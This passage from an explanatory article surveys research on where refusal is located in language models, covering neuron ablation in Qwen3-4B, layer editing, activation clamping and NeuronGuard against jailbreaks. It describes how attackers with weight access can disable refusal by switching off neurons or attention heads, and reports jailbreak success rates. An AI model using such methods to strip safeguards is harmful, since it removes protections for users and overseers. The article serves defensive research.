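Removing blocks from the aligned model gives a different ranking. That model's total is 7, so it still refuses without C but stops refusing without A or B. The removal test therefore marks A and B as decisive, while the copying test marks every block as useless. If the threshold were 3, the model would still refuse after losing any one block, and the removal test would show no weak point. A block's score depends on which other blocks are present, so no fixed list of scores can show which combination a defender should protect.

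In five of the six searches, adding a block sometimes reduced refusal. For example, the Qwen-based model refused 24 TwinPrompt requests with six blocks copied and 19 with all seven. This could happen because a block was trained with the aligned versions of the parts around it and receives unfamiliar inputs in a hybrid.

Some of these drops are probably noise. The models' replies were partly random, and each count covers only 30 requests. The search also favours lucky results because it picks the best of several candidates at every step except the last, when only one block remains. In the larger test, refusals fell only from 64 to 61 at the final step. The evidence that blocks depend on each other is much stronger than the evidence that adding aligned blocks does harm.

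### Fifty neurons and the wording of a refusal

Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a far sharper concentration. It reports that 50 of the 350,208 neurons in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, about 0.014%, control the model's refusal template. A neuron here is one number in the widened list inside an MLP. Switching off those 50 changed the format of the reply to 80% of 520 harmful requests. Unit 42 concludes that refusal is held in a thin layer that an attacker with access to the model's internals could disable, and recommends adding external filters, which Palo Alto Networks sells.

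The post doesn't say whether the model then answered the requests, but the paper behind it does. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) reports that only 3 of the 520 replies complied, all with disclaimers. In 296 cases the model replaced its stock refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical, often followed by a discussion of the legal consequences. Another 96 replies became hedged, and the researchers classed them as unclear. The 50 neurons therefore mostly determine how the model declines, and it still largely declines without them. The warnings persisted even after the researchers switched off 500 neurons.

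A smaller test in the same paper seems to contradict this. Switching off the same number of top-ranked neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into what the researchers counted as compliance. But they stopped each reply after 60 tokens and may have counted replies that opened with a warning as compliance. The larger test had a separate category for warnings, so it is probably more reliable.

The way Liu and colleagues found the neurons also helps explain what they control. The researchers measured refusal by the first word of the reply:

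refusal gap = average score of words such as "Sorry" − average score of words such as "Sure"

They then looked for neurons that affect this gap. On 200 new requests, switching off the top 50 neurons reduced the gap by 57%, while switching off 50 random ones made almost no difference. The selected neurons clearly affect the opening of the reply, but a search based on the first word will find neurons that determine that word and could miss those that detect harmful requests.

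The set of neurons also varies with the subject. For requests about suicide, about a third of the top 50 neurons were different, and the most important neuron for refusal in general was not in the top 500. Switching off the general set moved 7 of 17 replies about suicide from unclear to refusal.

Among other models, switching off 50 neurons reduced the refusal gap by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. Unit 42 suggests predicting such differences from a ratio that compares what the last layer adds to the refusal gap with what was already in the residual stream. Across 13 models, this ratio explained 81% of the variation in the effect of switching off neurons.

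That would make it a useful guide to this weakness. But a low ratio doesn't show that a model is safe, because its refusals may depend on a few components of another type. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Llama-2 in which disabling one attention head raised the success rate of attacks from 4% to 64%. They found their own method worked less well than gradient-based ones on Llama models.

### Reinforcing a few layers

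Attackers can try to get past refusal with specially written prompts, called jailbreaks, or by altering the model if they have its weights. Several defences strengthen the layers that seem to matter most for refusal.

In an early study, *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) removed runs of consecutive layers from a model until it answered harmful requests. They called the layers that appeared most often in those runs safety layers, and nearly all of them were early ones. This test is rather crude because early layers also help process the prompt, so a model without them may no longer be able to interpret the request.

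The defence changes the weights of the safety layers and a few middle layers to try to make several late layers, not only the last, point towards a refusal. Five kinds of jailbreak succeeded against Mistral-7B 85% to 100% of the time before editing, and 11.3% of the time on average afterwards. In Llama-2-7B, which was already harder to break, no success rate exceeded 1% after editing. Both models remained nearly as helpful as before.

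Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, limit activations while the model runs and leave the weights alone. They compared more than 30,000 prompts and found that jailbreaks push activations outside the region where ordinary harmful requests lie, most strongly in the early and middle layers. Their defence pulls unusual values back with this formula, where μ is the layer's average value:

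new value = α × tanh(β × (old value − μ)) + μ

The tanh function flattens out for large inputs, so it limits extreme activations while hardly changing ordinary ones. With α = 2, β = 0.5 and μ = 0, for example, 0.5 becomes 0.49 and 10 becomes 2. An automatic search chose the settings and kept the number of affected layers small. The chosen layers included 5 and 12 in Vicuna-7B, and 2 and 12 in Llama-2-7B.

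The paper's headline average defence rate of above 98% matches the results for Llama-2-7B, which resisted 92% of one kind of jailbreak and all of the other three. Vicuna-7B, which had no dedicated safety training, resisted all of one kind but only 44%, 58% and 76% of the others. Gao and colleagues attribute Vicuna's weaker results to the unclear boundary between safe and unsafe activations in weakly aligned models. Limiting activations can help a model use refusal behaviour it already has, but cannot add refusal behaviour it didn't learn in training.

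A method that doesn't require mapping the model's layers did better than limiting activations on Vicuna-7B. It makes the model analyse the intention behind a request before answering, and it stopped every jailbreak in this test. However, it nearly doubled the response time and lowered the quality of ordinary answers, whereas limiting activations had almost no effect on either. On a very small Qwen model, it stopped 45% of one kind of jailbreak, compared with 99% for limiting activations.

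The main experiments in both papers used existing jailbreaks, and neither paper tested an attacker who knew about the defence. Attack success rates may therefore not stay low once attackers design prompts to get around the edited layers or the activation limits.

### Early, middle and late layers

These studies disagree about where refusal lies partly because they measure different things:

| Study | What the researchers measured | Layers that mattered most |
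|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Which missing layers make the model answer harmful requests | Mostly early, such as 2 to 6 of Mistral-7B's 32 |
| Gao and colleagues | How far jailbreaks move the activations | Early and middle |
| Zong and colleagues | Which MLP weights restore refusal in an unaligned model | 8 to 11 of 28 or 32 |
| Liu and colleagues | Which neurons affect the first word of a reply | 29 to 35 of 36 |

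All four results could be true of the same model. Early layers might help it recognise a harmful request, while late layers choose the words of the refusal. Small samples probably also caused some of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues repeated two earlier analyses that had used at most about 100 prompts of each type, and the patterns changed when they added more prompts.

Studies also disagree about which type of component matters most for refusal. Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after its training as a chat model, and found that all the weight changes above their threshold were in attention. Yet in the copying experiment, MLP weights restored far more refusals than attention weights did. Besides the difference in models, one likely reason is that many MLP changes, each below the threshold, can add up to a large effect. The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance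 here, as the size of a weight was to the damage from a bit flip.

### Training refusal to spread

*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) retrains a model so that more neurons take part in refusing, which is meant to make refusal less dependent on any small group of them. Rotation, by contrast, leaves each component's role unchanged. NeuronGuard is designed for developers who are already fine-tuning a model for some task and want to keep its refusal behaviour intact.

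Every 200 training steps, the method fits a simple classifier in each layer to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It marks the 5% of neurons that point most strongly towards "harmful". The model then processes each harmful request twice, once normally and once with the marked neurons switched off, and training minimises

safety loss = refusal error normally + refusal error with neurons off + difference between the two outputs

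Because some neurons are switched off, the others have to learn to refuse. As they do, the next classifier marks some of them, and training spreads refusal to more neurons. If the safety loss and the developer's own task pull the weights in opposite directions, the method removes the conflicting part of one of the two updates.

The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it learns to classify film reviews. The last column gives the rates when an attacker removes the neurons that seem to carry refusal.

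| Defence | Most successful of five jailbreaks | Removal of refusal neurons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 89% |
| Layer-specific editing | 13% | 49% |
| SafeNeuron, an earlier neuron-level defence | 7% | 22% |
| Refusal training alone | 11% | 71% |
| NeuronGuard without the output-difference term | 13% | 78% |
| NeuronGuard with a fixed list of neurons | 5% | 29% |
| NeuronGuard | 1% | 4% |

Ordinary refusal training stops most of the jailbreaks but gives little protection against neuron removal. Reinforcing selected layers works better, but the attack still succeeds about half the time.

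Updating the list of refusal neurons during training matters too. With a fixed list, the attack succeeded 29% of the time, presumably because refusal had moved to neurons not on the list. The best choice of weights also changed during adversarial training of vision transformers.

The fifth row is harder to explain. Training with the marked neurons switched off gave no more protection than refusal training alone unless the method also kept the two outputs similar. So forcing other neurons to learn refusal is not enough by itself. The evidence that refusal spreads is also indirect, since it rests on the full method making refusal much harder to remove.

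Gao and colleagues tested defence-aware attacks. One searched for refusal neurons again after each of five rounds of removal, and succeeded 9% of the time. Another looked for neurons that a simple classifier would miss, and succeeded 5% of the time. This evidence is better than the evidence for either layer-based defence. But these attacks were also weaker than the standard attack against the undefended model, succeeding 83% and 75% of the time compared with 89%, so they may not be the strongest available.

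The researchers assume that the attacker has the model's weights. Such an attacker could retrain the model, which is a known way to weaken refusal. They didn't test retraining, so it is unclear whether refusal that many neurons share would also take longer to train away.

They also offer a mathematical guarantee, based on the same reasoning as the earlier calculation for critical bits. The fewer refusal neurons an attacker can reach, the lower the chance of exploiting at least one. But the proof assumes the marked neurons are switched off, while the released model runs with them on. It also assumes that exploiting one neuron is enough, although spreading refusal is supposed to force the attacker to disable many. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof is.

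Ordinary performance fell only slightly on most tasks. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 93% to 92% in the Llama model, though a Qwen model's accuracy on mathematical word problems fell from 65% to 58%. The researchers measured task accuracy and attack success, but not how often the model refused harmless requests. This gap is important because copying refusal between models also produced many unwanted refusals.

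### Finding a behaviour and changing it

Targeted defences usually assume that a behaviour is best changed where it is located in the model. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, using facts such as which country Paris is in.

They located each fact by causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject of a sentence ("Paris") so that the model can no longer complete it correctly, then restores the original activations a few layers at a time to see where the right answer returns. They then edited the MLP weights in various layers to replace the fact with a false one. If tracing were a good way to choose which layers to edit, the edits should have worked best where it had found the fact.

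Edits were no more successful where tracing effects were stronger. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between tracing and editing success across 652 facts was slightly negative (−0.13). In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

Edits succeeded in almost every layer except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to explain. But this also supports the main conclusion that a developer can often override a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it, probably because every layer adds to the same residual stream.

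A later study, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026), found more support for tracing in models that fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. Tracing pointed to MLPs in the early to middle layers, and edits in roughly the same region worked best. The match was not exact, so the researchers chose the layers by measuring how well edits worked there.

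Editing the right location worked less well when the new fact was several tokens long. These models fill in an answer gradually, but the researchers had optimised the edit only for a completely blank answer. Optimising it for partly filled answers as well restored much of the lost performance at the same location.

Facts and refusal may differ, but the experiments on layer-specific editing suggest that the same caution applies to refusal. Without any defence, four kinds of jailbreak succeeded against Mistral-7B 96% of the time on average. Editing only layer 4, one of the safety layers, reduced this to 21%. Editing only layer 13, which is not a safety layer, reduced it to 25%, while editing only layer 26 left it at 87%. The map of safety layers correctly excluded layer 26, but it also excluded layer 13, where editing worked almost as well as at layer 4.

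The kind of training also mattered. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned only the safety layers on the same data in the ordinary way, which trains just the final output, the model became significantly more resistant to only one of four kinds of jailbreak. NeuronGuard also relies on a map, but uses it to choose which neurons to switch off while the others learn to refuse.
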